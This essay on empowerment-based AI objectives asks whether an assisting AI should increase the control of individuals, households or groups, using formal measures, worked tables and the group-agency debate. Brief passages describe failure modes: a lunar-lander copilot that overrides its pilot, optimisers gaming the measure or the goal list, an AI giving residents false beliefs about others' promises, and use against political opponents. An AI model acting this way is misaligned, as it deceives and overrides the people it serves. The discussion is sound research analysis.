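# Individuals, Groups, Firms and States: Whose Control Should an Empowering AI Increase?

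## What empowerment measures, and why the choice of unit matters

Most proposals for a helpful AI system have it work out what a person wants and then help bring that about. Some researchers instead propose that the system should increase people's control over their own future and let them choose their own goals. The usual measure of that control is empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Before using it to calculate how much control an agent has, someone must decide who or what the agent is.

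An assistant might run the locks, heating, shared car and common calendar in a home with three residents. It could widen the options of one resident, such as the one who bought it, or of each resident separately. It could also widen what the household can do as a whole, for instance by pooling money and free evenings for a trip that no resident could manage alone. One action often serves all three aims, but they conflict when two residents need the car at the same hour, or when pooling money leaves one resident unable to spend their share on something else.

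### Control in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two such questions separate four possibilities and three separate eight, so a choice among k equally likely possibilities carries log₂ k bits. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that observing one of them yields, on average, about the other. For an action A and a later state S it is

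I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state beforehand and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Channel capacity is the largest value this difference can reach when the sender may choose freely how often to use each input. It is the highest rate at which inputs can reliably determine outputs.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a channel whose inputs are the agent's possible actions and whose output is what the agent can later sense. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment* as the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing the actions.

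Suppose a resident has a panel with four buttons. If each button reliably produces a different result, the resident's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons switch on the same lamp, it is 0 bits. It is also 0 if every button produces one of four results at random, because the result doesn't depend on which button the resident chooses. Where outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that can step in four directions or stay put. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in n steps.

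The measure concerns potential control, so a resident who never touches the panel still has 2 bits. It also contains no goals, so every distinguishable outcome counts equally. Salge and colleagues see this as much of its appeal, since people prefer owning a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. They also note a drawback, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state that leaves it with few options.

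### From a motive for robots to help for people

Empowerment was first used to motivate the agent itself, giving a robot something to pursue when it has no task. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) extended it to the people around the robot. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm a human being, but a robot has no workable definition of "harm". Salge and Polani therefore proposed rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which is that the robot should keep the human's empowerment high. They did not present these rules as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they ranked them below the robot's main job.

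*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training signal by adding the person's empowerment, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. In one simulation, a person stood at the centre of a grid, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's destination succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when it treated every square as a possible goal. It usually failed by pushing a block onto the square the person wanted, after which the person waited beside the block and gave no further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial. The inferring assistant also succeeded in every trial when it was given two candidate goals, one of them correct, and it then took fewer steps than the empowerment assistant (2.57 on average against 4.8).

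Du and colleagues also had 20 people steer a simulated lunar lander with a software copilot. The pairs landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that received an empowerment bonus. The bonus was the spread of final positions over ten random simulated flights, used as a proxy for channel capacity. When the researchers set its weight too high, the copilot overrode the pilot's attempts to land and hovered instead, presumably because a lander in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

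Channel capacity takes a lot of computation in larger settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced it with effective empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about the future, given how the person actually behaves rather than the best behaviour imaginable. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated human partner scored about 91, against 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and is equally likely to care about each one.

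By 2025 researchers had applied the approach to assistants built on language models. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant on existing programs, without user ratings. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a set threshold, then stop. Predictable code carries little information about where the program is going, so the programmer takes over when the next choice matters. The threshold is only a rough proxy for empowerment. Of 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a version of the same model without this training that was limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had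 accepted. All the tasks were competition-style puzzles, so the results cover only a narrow part of programming.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

The hovering copilot had raised a count of options when the pilot had a particular option in mind. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back into the measure without asking the AI to guess which one a person holds. They start from a list of goals the person might have, each of them a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is 1 if g already holds. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1, and it is 0 if everything ends with g unattained. C(g) is thus the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, marked down for delay. Individual power adds these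 up over the list:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Under one axiom, adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. Under another, a few reliable capabilities are worth more than many doubtful ones, which requires the exponent ζ to be above 1; they suggest 2. Four goals give 2 bits if the person is sure to attain whichever one they try for, just like the panel with four working buttons. If each goal has only an even chance of success, the four together give log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits with ζ = 2, the same as a single certain goal.

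The probabilities come from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a house has a heating system with a menu that none of the residents can work. The system's settings add to the residents' empowerment because some sequence of button presses would select them, but they add to individual power only to the extent that the residents would actually manage to select them.

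Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two measures relate. Between them they placed goal revelation, the number of bits that an onlooker who watches events unfold would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. Their result is a chain of inequalities:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions carry ≤ empowerment

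B is a lower bound on empowerment that rises with individual power, I. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, and no course of events satisfies more than one of them. If the person would usually attain whichever goal they pursued, an onlooker can guess the goal from the result and will be wrong at most a fraction 1 − 2^I / N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, converts that error rate into B, the minimum information the result must give about the goal. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the onlooker cannot learn more than the person's actions carry. Empowerment measures the most information that any behaviour could carry, so it must be at least B. With four goals, each certain to be attained if pursued, the error is 0 and B is 2 bits, so empowerment must be at least 2 bits.

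Individual power itself can exceed empowerment, and the chain does not imply otherwise. In 50,000 randomly generated situations, individual power averaged 1.23 bits, empowerment 0.59 and the floor B 0.27.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse, and for an assistant this is the more important half of the paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals, three time steps, and an assistant that chooses between two interfaces. One is a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options per step and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The switches don't affect the goals, and the person can't reach any goal while the board is active. The other interface freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like. Its empowerment is only log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of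 four goals at one of three moments or reach none. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switchboard, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

This is consistent with the guarantee that Myers and colleagues proved, which applies to a person who might care about any state equally, whereas nobody cares about the switches. How closely real homes and software resemble the switchboard is an empirical question. The random simulations do not settle it, because every outcome in them was a possible goal. Even under those favourable conditions, empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation best only 58 per cent of the time.

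Goal revelation is no safer as a target. If two buttons are swapped so that each delivers what the other should, an onlooker can still infer the person's goal from the result as well as before, even though the person's success rate drops from 90 per cent to zero in the paper's example. Individual power does reflect the swap, but somebody must supply the list of goals, and an AI that maximises the score may be able to game the choice of list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

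### Somebody has to choose the unit

Neither measure determines who the agent is. The formula for empowerment needs a set of actions and a set of later states, and whoever builds the model chooses the actions. Salge and colleagues note in a footnote that several actuators can always be treated as one. They have one agent's moving parts in mind, but the same algebra applies to the hands of three residents, and the result is then the empowerment of the household. Individual power can also be calculated for a household, given a list of its goals, such as moving to a bigger flat, and a model of how it acts. C and I then follow as before. Heitzig and Potham exclude this with an axiom they call individualism, under which the score for a population depends only on the power of individual humans. They adopt the axiom as a premise of their design and do not derive it from the rest of the theory.

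The choice can change what the assistant does. Suppose it can set up the home's controls in three ways, with every outcome certain. It can let the owner alone choose among eight settings. It can offer sixteen settings but change them only when all three residents ask. Or it can give each resident one two-way switch for their own room. Empowerment, in bits, comes out like this, where "alone" means that the other residents do nothing:

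| Arrangement | Owner alone | Each other resident alone | Household acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All must agree | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone runs their own room | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An assistant that counts only the owner picks the top row, and one that counts the household picks the middle row. One meant to leave no resident without control picks the bottom row, but it needs a rule other than addition for combining the residents' scores, because the top and bottom rows both total 3 bits.

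The experiments on assistance avoided this problem because each had only one person in it: a walker on the grid, a pilot, a cook or a programmer. Myers and colleagues write that whom to empower is a key consideration, that their paper assumes a single human, and that the same method with its sign reversed could be used to handicap political opponents. But the unit shifts easily, even in their own example of a risk, where the agent is a family. A family that has a child gives up many choices of holiday, and they note that an assistant should not stand in its way for that reason. The two parents, however, may disagree about having a child.

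There are three main answers to whose control should count. The first counts only individual people, so a household's control matters only for what it lets its members attain. The second also counts groups, giving families, firms, electorates and states their own entries. The third counts only individuals but includes in each person's entry their share in what their groups decide. On this view, the zeros in the middle row of the table leave out each resident's share in the group's decision, because any resident there can block a change, and can bring it about once the other two have asked for it.

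## The case for counting only individual persons

The view that only individual persons should count starts from the claim that only their lives can go well or badly. If the household in the shared home breaks up, each of the three residents may be better or worse off, but the household does not seem to be a fourth party for whom the break-up is good or bad. Groups also begin and end in ways that persons do not. The residents can dissolve their household by signing new leases, and two firms can merge over a weekend without changing what any employee is able to do. If an AI's objective counted groups in their own right, events like these could change the score, and anyone able to regroup people could change it on purpose.

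Philosophers call this view normative or ethical individualism. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, states it as the claim that individuals, and only individuals, "are the units of ultimate moral concern". Her book is about the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen began this tradition, and it inspired the measure of individual power that Heitzig and Potham use.

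Critics have often called the capability approach too individualistic, and Robeyns replies that they conflate different claims. Ontological individualism is the claim that only individuals and their properties exist. Explanatory individualism is the claim that facts about individuals can, in principle, explain every social phenomenon. Normative individualism concerns only whose interests count, so a person can hold it and reject the other two. Sen took much the same position when he analysed the household as a site of "cooperative conflict". Such an analysis is about what a wife herself can do, even though that depends heavily on her husband and on local custom.

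Another, more practical argument is that a figure for the whole group can hide a member who has nothing. The economist Frances Stewart proposed studying "group capabilities", which she defined as the average of the members' capabilities, because she saw them as a central source of violent conflict. Robeyns answers that capability researchers already compare group averages, such as those of women and men, and that normative individualism allows policies aimed at groups. An average can help find or explain a problem and still be a bad target. Two residents with 3 bits of power and one with 0 have the same average as three residents with 2 bits each, so an AI that maximised the average would rank the two groups equally.

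### Accepting group agents without counting them

Normative individualists can accept that groups act. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit are normative individualists, but they argue in a joint book that groups can be agents over and above their members. List explains in *Group agency and social ontology* that they think good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to a group as well as to its members, although group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Briggs reports in *The normative standing of group agents* that List and Pettit conclude that the law should give group agents rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than individuals have.

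A university, for example, has to own buildings, hire staff and sign contracts in order to teach. A normative individualist can support these powers because they benefit students and the public, and can support removing one when people would be better off without it. An AI designed on the same principle would help a firm when doing so expanded what individual people could attain, and would give no weight to the firm's own control.

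List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives a tentative reason to count an organisation for less than a person, even if both can form aims and act on them. He argues that group agents lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it feels like to be one. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system processes information as a single whole. Colleagues who send each other messages fall well short of a brain in that respect. The theory is controversial, so this argument can't support the individualist position on its own. But an individualist who gave it up could still point out that when a firm does badly, the harm falls on people, such as its workers or owners.

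Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, accepts most of this but disputes what Robeyns infers from it. He divides normative individualism into two claims, that real human beings are what ultimately matters and that each of them is, at the outset, equally important. In his view, neither claim determines which units an evaluation should use. He argues that the laws, customs and expectations that attach to women as a group will shape the lives of women decades from now, many of them not yet born, and nobody can list those women today. An evaluation that measures a policy's effects only on individual members of the present population will therefore miss some of its effects. Lyon concludes that an evaluation can assess the standing of the group, even though individuals remain the reason for caring about it.

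This is a serious objection to any AI that considers only the people in front of it. It has less force against an AI that plans with a model of the future, because such a system can include people it cannot name, much as a pension fund plans for members who have yet to join. If the AI's forecasts are poor, a group's standing may be its best evidence of how those people will fare. It would then use the group's standing as an indicator, and its objective could still count only individual persons.

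### From axioms to a score

Heitzig and Potham give the fullest formal version of the view in their 2026 paper. They want a single number, P, for the power of a whole population at one moment, and they derive it from nine axioms labelled P0 to P8. Four of these contain most of the moral content:

- P0, individualism: P depends only on the individual power, I, of each person.
- P1, anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which amount. If the owner and a lodger swapped their levels of power, P would stay the same.
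- P6, inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the giver does not end up with less than the receiver.
- P7, limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, some losses to one of them are too large for any gain to the other to make up.

P1 is close to Lyon's second claim. P0 goes further than his first, since it also fixes the units. Neither axiom protects the weak. Simply adding up the residents' bits would satisfy both, and a total of individuals can hide a powerless member just as a group score can. The protection has to come from P6 or P7.

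Axiom P2 requires P to rise smoothly whenever anyone's power rises. Under axiom P3, a person whose power is the same in two situations does not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with anonymity, these axioms imply that P must apply the same function f to each person's power, add up the results, and apply a second function F to the sum.

P5 requires that the ranking of situations stay the same if everybody's goals take equally longer to reach. Such a delay multiplies every capability by the same factor and, because I is a logarithm, lowers everyone's I by the same number of bits. Only three kinds of curve for f preserve the ranking under every such shift: one that climbs ever more steeply, a straight line, and one that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Inequality aversion on its own rules out the first two, because it requires an extra bit to be worth less to someone who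 already has more. So does limited trade-off, because a curve without a ceiling would let a large enough gain to one person make up for any loss to another.

P4 sets the ceiling at zero by requiring that the arrival of an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. P8 makes the scores of one person's unrelated situations add up, which forces F to be a logarithm. The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all persons and ξ (the Greek letter xi), a number above 0, sets how strongly the score opposes inequality. Each term 2^(−ξI) works as a measure of one person's lack of power. With ξ = 1 it is 1 for someone with 0 bits, ½ for someone with 1 bit, ¼ for 2 bits and ⅛ for 3. P goes up when the sum of these terms goes down.

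Applied to the three ways of setting up the shared home, the formula gives the following, if each resident's individual power equals what that resident could control when acting alone:

| Arrangement | Power of the three residents, in bits | Sum of terms (ξ = 1) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 3, 0, 0 | 2.125 | −1.09 |
| All must agree | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | −1.58 |
| Everyone runs their own room | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | −0.58 |

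The AI would let everyone run their own room, which a plain total could not rank above leaving everything to the owner. Negative scores are normal here, and Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of P as aggregate disempowerment with the sign reversed. The ranking approaches that of a plain total as ξ shrinks towards 0, and comes to depend on the weakest person alone as ξ grows.

### How much protection the weakest person gets

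Corollary 4.1 of the same paper applies the formula to a plan that would take away a person's last bit of choice. Suppose that person and k others each start with 1 bit. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the k others, however large, can make up for the loss.

The proof compares the sum before and after the plan. Before the plan, each of the k + 1 people contributes 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1) / 2^ξ, which is at most 1 when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 1 and the others contribute more than zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and P has fallen. This protects a person against one other when ξ = 1, because the sum starts at ½ + ½ = 1, and against three others when ξ = 2, because it starts at 4 × ¼ = 1.

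In the first version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) already listed protecting a person's "last" bit of power among their aims, which they met by choosing ξ of at least 1. The 2026 axioms require only that ξ be above 0. If ξ is below 1, the corollary protects nobody, because even one other person is more than it allows.

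Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may look extreme, especially in how strongly they penalize inequality. They defend the axioms by appealing to "minimal individual rights", an idea they cite from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. One bit is the final say over one yes-or-no matter, so a person's last bit seems a natural minimum for such rights to secure.

The formula fits that defence only loosely. One would expect a right to hold however many people would gain from breaching it, but this protection fails if enough others gain. With ξ = 1 and two others, a plan that takes one person from 1 bit to 0 passes if both others rise above 2 bits. With a thousand others, it passes if each gains about 0.0015 bits, which might only mean attaining goals already within reach slightly more reliably. To protect one person against a million others on the corollary's terms,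 ξ would have to be about 20. But then a loss of 0.01 bits to someone who has 1 bit would outweigh any gains, however large, to more than 150,000 people who have 2 bits each.

Delay invariance means that only differences in power affect the ranking, so the corollary applies to more than a person's last bit. It holds equally for two people who start with 10 bits each, or about a thousand goals that each is sure to attain. If ξ is 1, the AI would refuse to halve one person's options to about five hundred, even if this gave the other a million. Many people would want an AI to refuse when the loser is about to be left with no choice at all, but it is much harder to see which minimal right a loser with five hundred options left could claim.

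A designer who wanted a true floor would have to add it separately, such as by forbidding any action that pushes a person below a set level. Heitzig and Potham consider using their long-term score as a constraint on an AI that otherwise assists its current user. But that constraint would apply to the aggregate, so one person could still fall below that level while the aggregate held steady.

### Projects that most people want

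Strong protection of the weakest can block changes that nearly everyone would welcome. Suppose one resident of a twenty-person building has 1 bit of power and the others have 3 bits each. Turning the courtyard into a workshop would give each of the other nineteen another bit, doubling the number of goals they can reach, but would take half a bit from the weakest resident. With ξ = 2, the sum of the terms rises from 0.547 to 0.574, so P falls and the AI would not convert the courtyard. With ξ = 1, the sum falls from 2.875 to 1.895, and the AI would favour the workshop.

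Whether the project goes ahead thus depends on a single parameter, ξ, whose value the axioms leave to the designer. Even with ξ = 2, the weakest resident has no veto, since the project would pass if a redesign gave her back a twentieth of a bit. An AI with this objective would have reason to look for such a redesign before giving up on the workshop, roughly as one might hope a fair-minded architect would.

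The score cannot reflect her consent. She may want the workshop badly enough to accept fewer options elsewhere, but under P0 only levels of power count, and the AI deliberately forms no view about which goals people actually have. The theory can partly answer this objection, because "the courtyard is a workshop" can be one of the possible goals on each resident's list. An AI that obstructed the residents when they tried to build the workshop would then lower their capability to reach that goal. The objection therefore has more force against an AI that decides on projects itself than against one that leaves such decisions to the residents.

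Individual power also covers some of what people achieve together, because the model behind it includes how others are likely to behave. If the neighbours would probably help, a resident's chance of getting a workshop goes up. However, *Individualism and the Capability Approach*, a handbook chapter, argues that the capability approach must account for capabilities that arise from collective action and that no single person could achieve. Valuing cooperation for the sake of individual scores also carries a risk. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. For example, it might tell each resident that all the others had already promised to help.

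### Principle or convenience

A sceptic might suspect that persons are the units here because they are easy to model, and there is some support for this. In their first version, Heitzig and Potham wrote that they concentrated on the aspects of power that a robot could reliably infer from the structure of its world model, rather than trying to capture all of them. They also named tractability as an aim and noted that adding up a separate term for each person makes the score easier to estimate from samples.

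Convenience doesn't explain why Heitzig and Potham count persons rather than groups, because a sum over households or firms would be just as easy to sample. They mention in a footnote that one could define the power of any group in a similar way and include it, and they give no argument against doing so. Individualism is a premise of their derivation, so the proof shows what follows for someone who already counts only persons and accepts the other axioms. The reasons for counting only persons have to come from arguments like those of Robeyns and List.

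Ease of inference has more influence on what the score leaves out about each person. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied a person's ability to affect other people's power, and they recommend combining game theory with empirical work to do so. This is a gap in a theory meant to prevent domination. An employer and a self-employed neighbour might each score 5 bits even if the employer could cut the options of fifty workers tomorrow. The employer's threat would count only through its predicted effect on what the workers can attain.

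They also leave open who belongs in the sum. They expect disputes about who counts as human and about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The formula makes the dispute about population ethics hard to postpone. Under P4, a newcomer with unlimited power would leave P unchanged, so under P2 a newcomer with any less power must lower it. If a fourth resident with 1 bit joins three who have 1 bit each, and nobody else loses power, P drops from −0.58 to −1. An AI that used P to compare populations of different sizes would therefore rank the outcome without the newcomer higher.

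## The case for counting groups as well

A group can control things that none of its members controls. A trade union may be able to settle the pay scale for a whole factory, which no worker could do alone. If an AI's objective adds up the power of individual people, the union's control may add very little to the total. The AI could then neglect the union, or weaken it, with little effect on its score.

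Anyone who wants to give groups their own entries must defend two claims, that groups have control their members lack and that this control matters in itself, apart from what it does for people. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. List and Pettit, who wrote the best-known defence of group agency, accept that groups have control but, as normative individualists, deny that it matters in itself.

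### What a sum over persons leaves out

In one arrangement of the shared home, there are sixteen possible settings, and the home switches to a new one only when all three residents ask for it. Each resident had 0 bits there, on the assumption that the others do nothing. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of individual power that instead averages the other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have.

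Suppose each of the other two residents is equally likely to ask for any of the sixteen settings. The chance that both ask for the one a given resident wants is 1/16 × 1/16, or 1 in 256. The setting already in place counts as attained. With ζ = 2, the resident's power is then log₂ (1 + 15 × (1/256)²), or about 0.0003 bits, while the household has 4 bits when its three residents choose together.

Much of this gap comes from oversimplifying how the residents behave. Suppose they meet first, draw lots to decide whose favourite setting to adopt, and then all ask for it. A resident wins the draw a third of the time, and when someone else wins, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the winner wants the same setting, so the resident succeeds with probability 0.375. That is worth log₂ (1 + 15 × 0.375²), or about 1.64 bits. A two-way switch for each resident's own room was worth only 1 bit, so an AI that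 counted only the three residents would now prefer the shared arrangement.

An AI with a good model of meetings, votes and promises can therefore capture much of the control that groups have without giving groups any entries. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to improve collective decisions, for example by supplying information and moderating conflicts fairly, but this is an intuition they have not analysed.

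Better modelling narrows the gap to 2.36 bits but doesn't close it, because the household can be certain of getting any of the sixteen settings, while each resident gets the one they want only if the draw favours them. Whether that gap is a loss to anybody depends on whether the household's control matters in itself.

### Unions, savings groups and Sen's reply

Researchers on the capability approach have had a similar argument about poverty. The sociologist Peter Evans argued in 2002 that poor people often gain the freedoms they value only through organised groups such as unions and village councils. Solava Ibrahim, who studied self-help groups, called capabilities collective if people have them only because they belong to a group. Frances Stewart's "group capabilities" are different because they are averages, which would exist even if the members never acted together.

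Sen replied that such capabilities belong to individuals, although they depend on other people. A savings group shows why this is plausible. Ten people each pay 20 a month into a pot, and each month one of them, in an order drawn by lot, takes the 200 to buy a sewing machine. Each would need ten months to save that much alone. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a person's capability to get the machine is about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) when saving alone and about 0.76 on average in the group. The members' own scores already include the whole benefit, so an extra entry for the group would count it twice.

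Sen's reply applies less well to a union. Suppose a union of thirty workers can win any one of four demands (higher pay, shorter hours, safer machines or fixed shifts), and the workers choose by vote. Whichever demand wins, its effects fall on the workers, and Sen's reply covers those effects. But no single worker controls the choice. Someone who wants fixed shifts gets them only if enough colleagues want them too. Sen's reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that the union's control matters in itself, but it doesn't show that the union has no control of its own.

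### Three judges and an inconsistent majority

List and Pettit's argument that some groups are agents starts from a voting problem that Pettit named the discursive dilemma. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* gives the usual example, in which three judges must decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if he had a contractual duty not to do something and did it anyway.

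| | Did he have the duty? | Did he do the act? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. A different voting threshold would not help if the court gives the judges equal weight and settles every statement by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that statement. "He had the duty", "he did the act" and "he is not liable" have two votes each, so the rule must treat all three alike. If it accepts them, the court holds that both conditions for liability are met and that he is not liable. If it rejects them, the court holds him liable for something that he had no duty to avoid and did not do.

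List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. Their theorem, as Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets four conditions on a rule for combining members' views. The rule must work for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are consistent. It must also always produce complete and consistent verdicts, weigh members equally, and decide every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement. No rule meets all four conditions, so a group has to give up at least one.

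The court could demand larger majorities. With k statements, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the three judges this means unanimity, and the court could then answer none of its three questions. It could instead let one judge decide, but it would lose what the other two know. Majority voting would also be consistent if discussion lined up the members' views along a single scale from left to right, but List and Pettit see no good reason to expect that. They prefer to stop deciding each statement only by the votes on that statement.

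The judges can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, in which case the defendant is liable, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case he is not. Two courts whose judges held identical views could therefore reach opposite verdicts by using different procedures. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy could mean either procedure.

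A group can even adopt a view that every member rejects, as in an example of Pettit's that Moen reports in abstract form. Suppose the three residents agree to buy a van if and only if they can afford it, can park it and would use it. One doubts that they can afford it, another that they can park it, and the third that they would use it. All three therefore oppose buying it, but each condition has a majority of two to one, so a household that votes on the conditions buys the van. An AI that asked each resident only whether to buy the van would predict the wrong outcome, because it wouldn't know how the household decides.

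### From group decisions to group agents

The members' views on all the issues, together with the procedure, still determine what the group thinks, but their views on one issue alone do not determine the group's view of that issue. List and Pettit infer that a group with a working procedure forms judgments of its own, and that it is an agent if it also has aims and acts on them.

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), supports this with an argument from social science. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same for states. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. List doesn't extend the argument to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or to workers on strike and villagers who cooperate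 to provide a public good. The strikers and villagers achieve something together, but the agents are still the individuals.

List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people and rules instead of electronics. If so, anyone who calls a trading program an agent because of how it behaves has a similar reason to call the bank that runs it an agent.

The main objection is that talk of group agents is only shorthand for what individuals do. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) appeals to parsimony, the principle that we should ascribe no more minds than we need to explain what happens. He grants that majorities can be inconsistent but argues that individuals still control the result, because they can vote strategically or decide what goes on the agenda.

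The three judges can illustrate this too. Judge B thinks the defendant is not liable, but he can see that the court will reach the opposite verdict if it votes on the premises. So he votes, against his own belief, that there was no duty. Judge C sincerely votes the same way, which makes a majority, and the court finds the defendant not liable. B's aims explain the verdict better than any reasoning by the court. The court is also now committed to the view that there was no duty, though two of its three judges believe there was one.

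Some evidence supports the sceptics. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes itself as a first empirical test of whether the dilemma requires social science to accept that groups have minds. It found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions.

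These objections may defeat the idea that a court has a mind, but they are much weaker against the claim that it has control. Judge B's manoeuvre is worth trying only because the court's verdict binds the defendant, which B could not do alone. The measures of control also do not require a mind, so both empowerment and individual power can be calculated for a household. Moen himself allows that modelling a group as an agent can be useful, although strategic voting limits how well such a model predicts. An AI should therefore model the procedure and the members together, since a model of the court as a single reasoner would not account for Judge B's vote.

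### Whether a group's control matters in itself

The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) argues that List and Pettit cannot stop at the claim that groups are agents. In her view, the unity that makes a rational agent always comes from effort and will rather than from nature, and a group can achieve it just as a single person can. If she is right, a normative individualist must explain why agency should count for so much in a person and for nothing in a group.

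List accepts that if moral status rested on capacities for agency, groups or AI systems with human-like capacities would deserve a human-like status. But he holds that moral status requires the capacity for conscious experience, which he thinks today's organisations clearly lack. The disagreement is therefore about what gives something moral status, so more evidence about courts or firms cannot settle it.

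The claim that a firm's control matters in itself is also awkward because an AI that accepted it would have some reason to keep a firm going even if closing it harmed no one, including its workers, owners and customers. It is hard to say for whose sake the AI would be acting.

Supporters of counting groups can make a more modest case. List distinguishes rights that rest on the holder's own moral importance from derivative rights, which are justified because they serve someone else. An AI's objective could include unions on a similar derivative basis, to make up for effects on workers' lives that the AI forecasts badly. This argument requires only that groups have control, and it would no longer apply if the forecasts improved.

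### What an AI could measure

Heitzig and Potham sketch a method in a footnote. An AI could take any subset of people, consider how well they could attain collective goals, and compute the group's power as it would one person's. The population's score could then depend on the power of every such subset.

The hard part is predicting how each group would act if it had a given goal. If the AI assumes that members act as one, it measures what they could do together, and almost any crowd looks powerful. The pedestrians on a busy street could close it to traffic if they all sat down in the road, but nobody has organised them and they are very unlikely to. A realistic model has to include the reasons people with a common goal fail to act on it, such as the hope that others will do the work.

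The number of groups is another difficulty. A population of n people has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Three residents form 7: three individuals, three pairs and the whole household. Thirty workers form 1,073,741,823, and each worker belongs to about 537 million of them.

Because these groups overlap, the same control enters the score many times. When the owner alone chooses among eight settings, the owner's 3 bits appear in the entry for the owner, in two pairs and in the household, so a plain total shows 12 bits where there are only 3. Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power, applied to all seven groups with ξ = 1, gives these results:

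| Arrangement | Single persons | Pairs | Household | Sum of terms | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.81 |
| All must agree | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 6.06 | −2.60 |
| Everyone runs their own room | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.38 | −1.25 |

The arrangement that gives the household the most control still comes last, by a wider margin than when only persons counted. The formula gives very little weight to units that are already powerful, so the household's 4 bits barely affect the sum, while each of the six powerless groups adds 1 to it.

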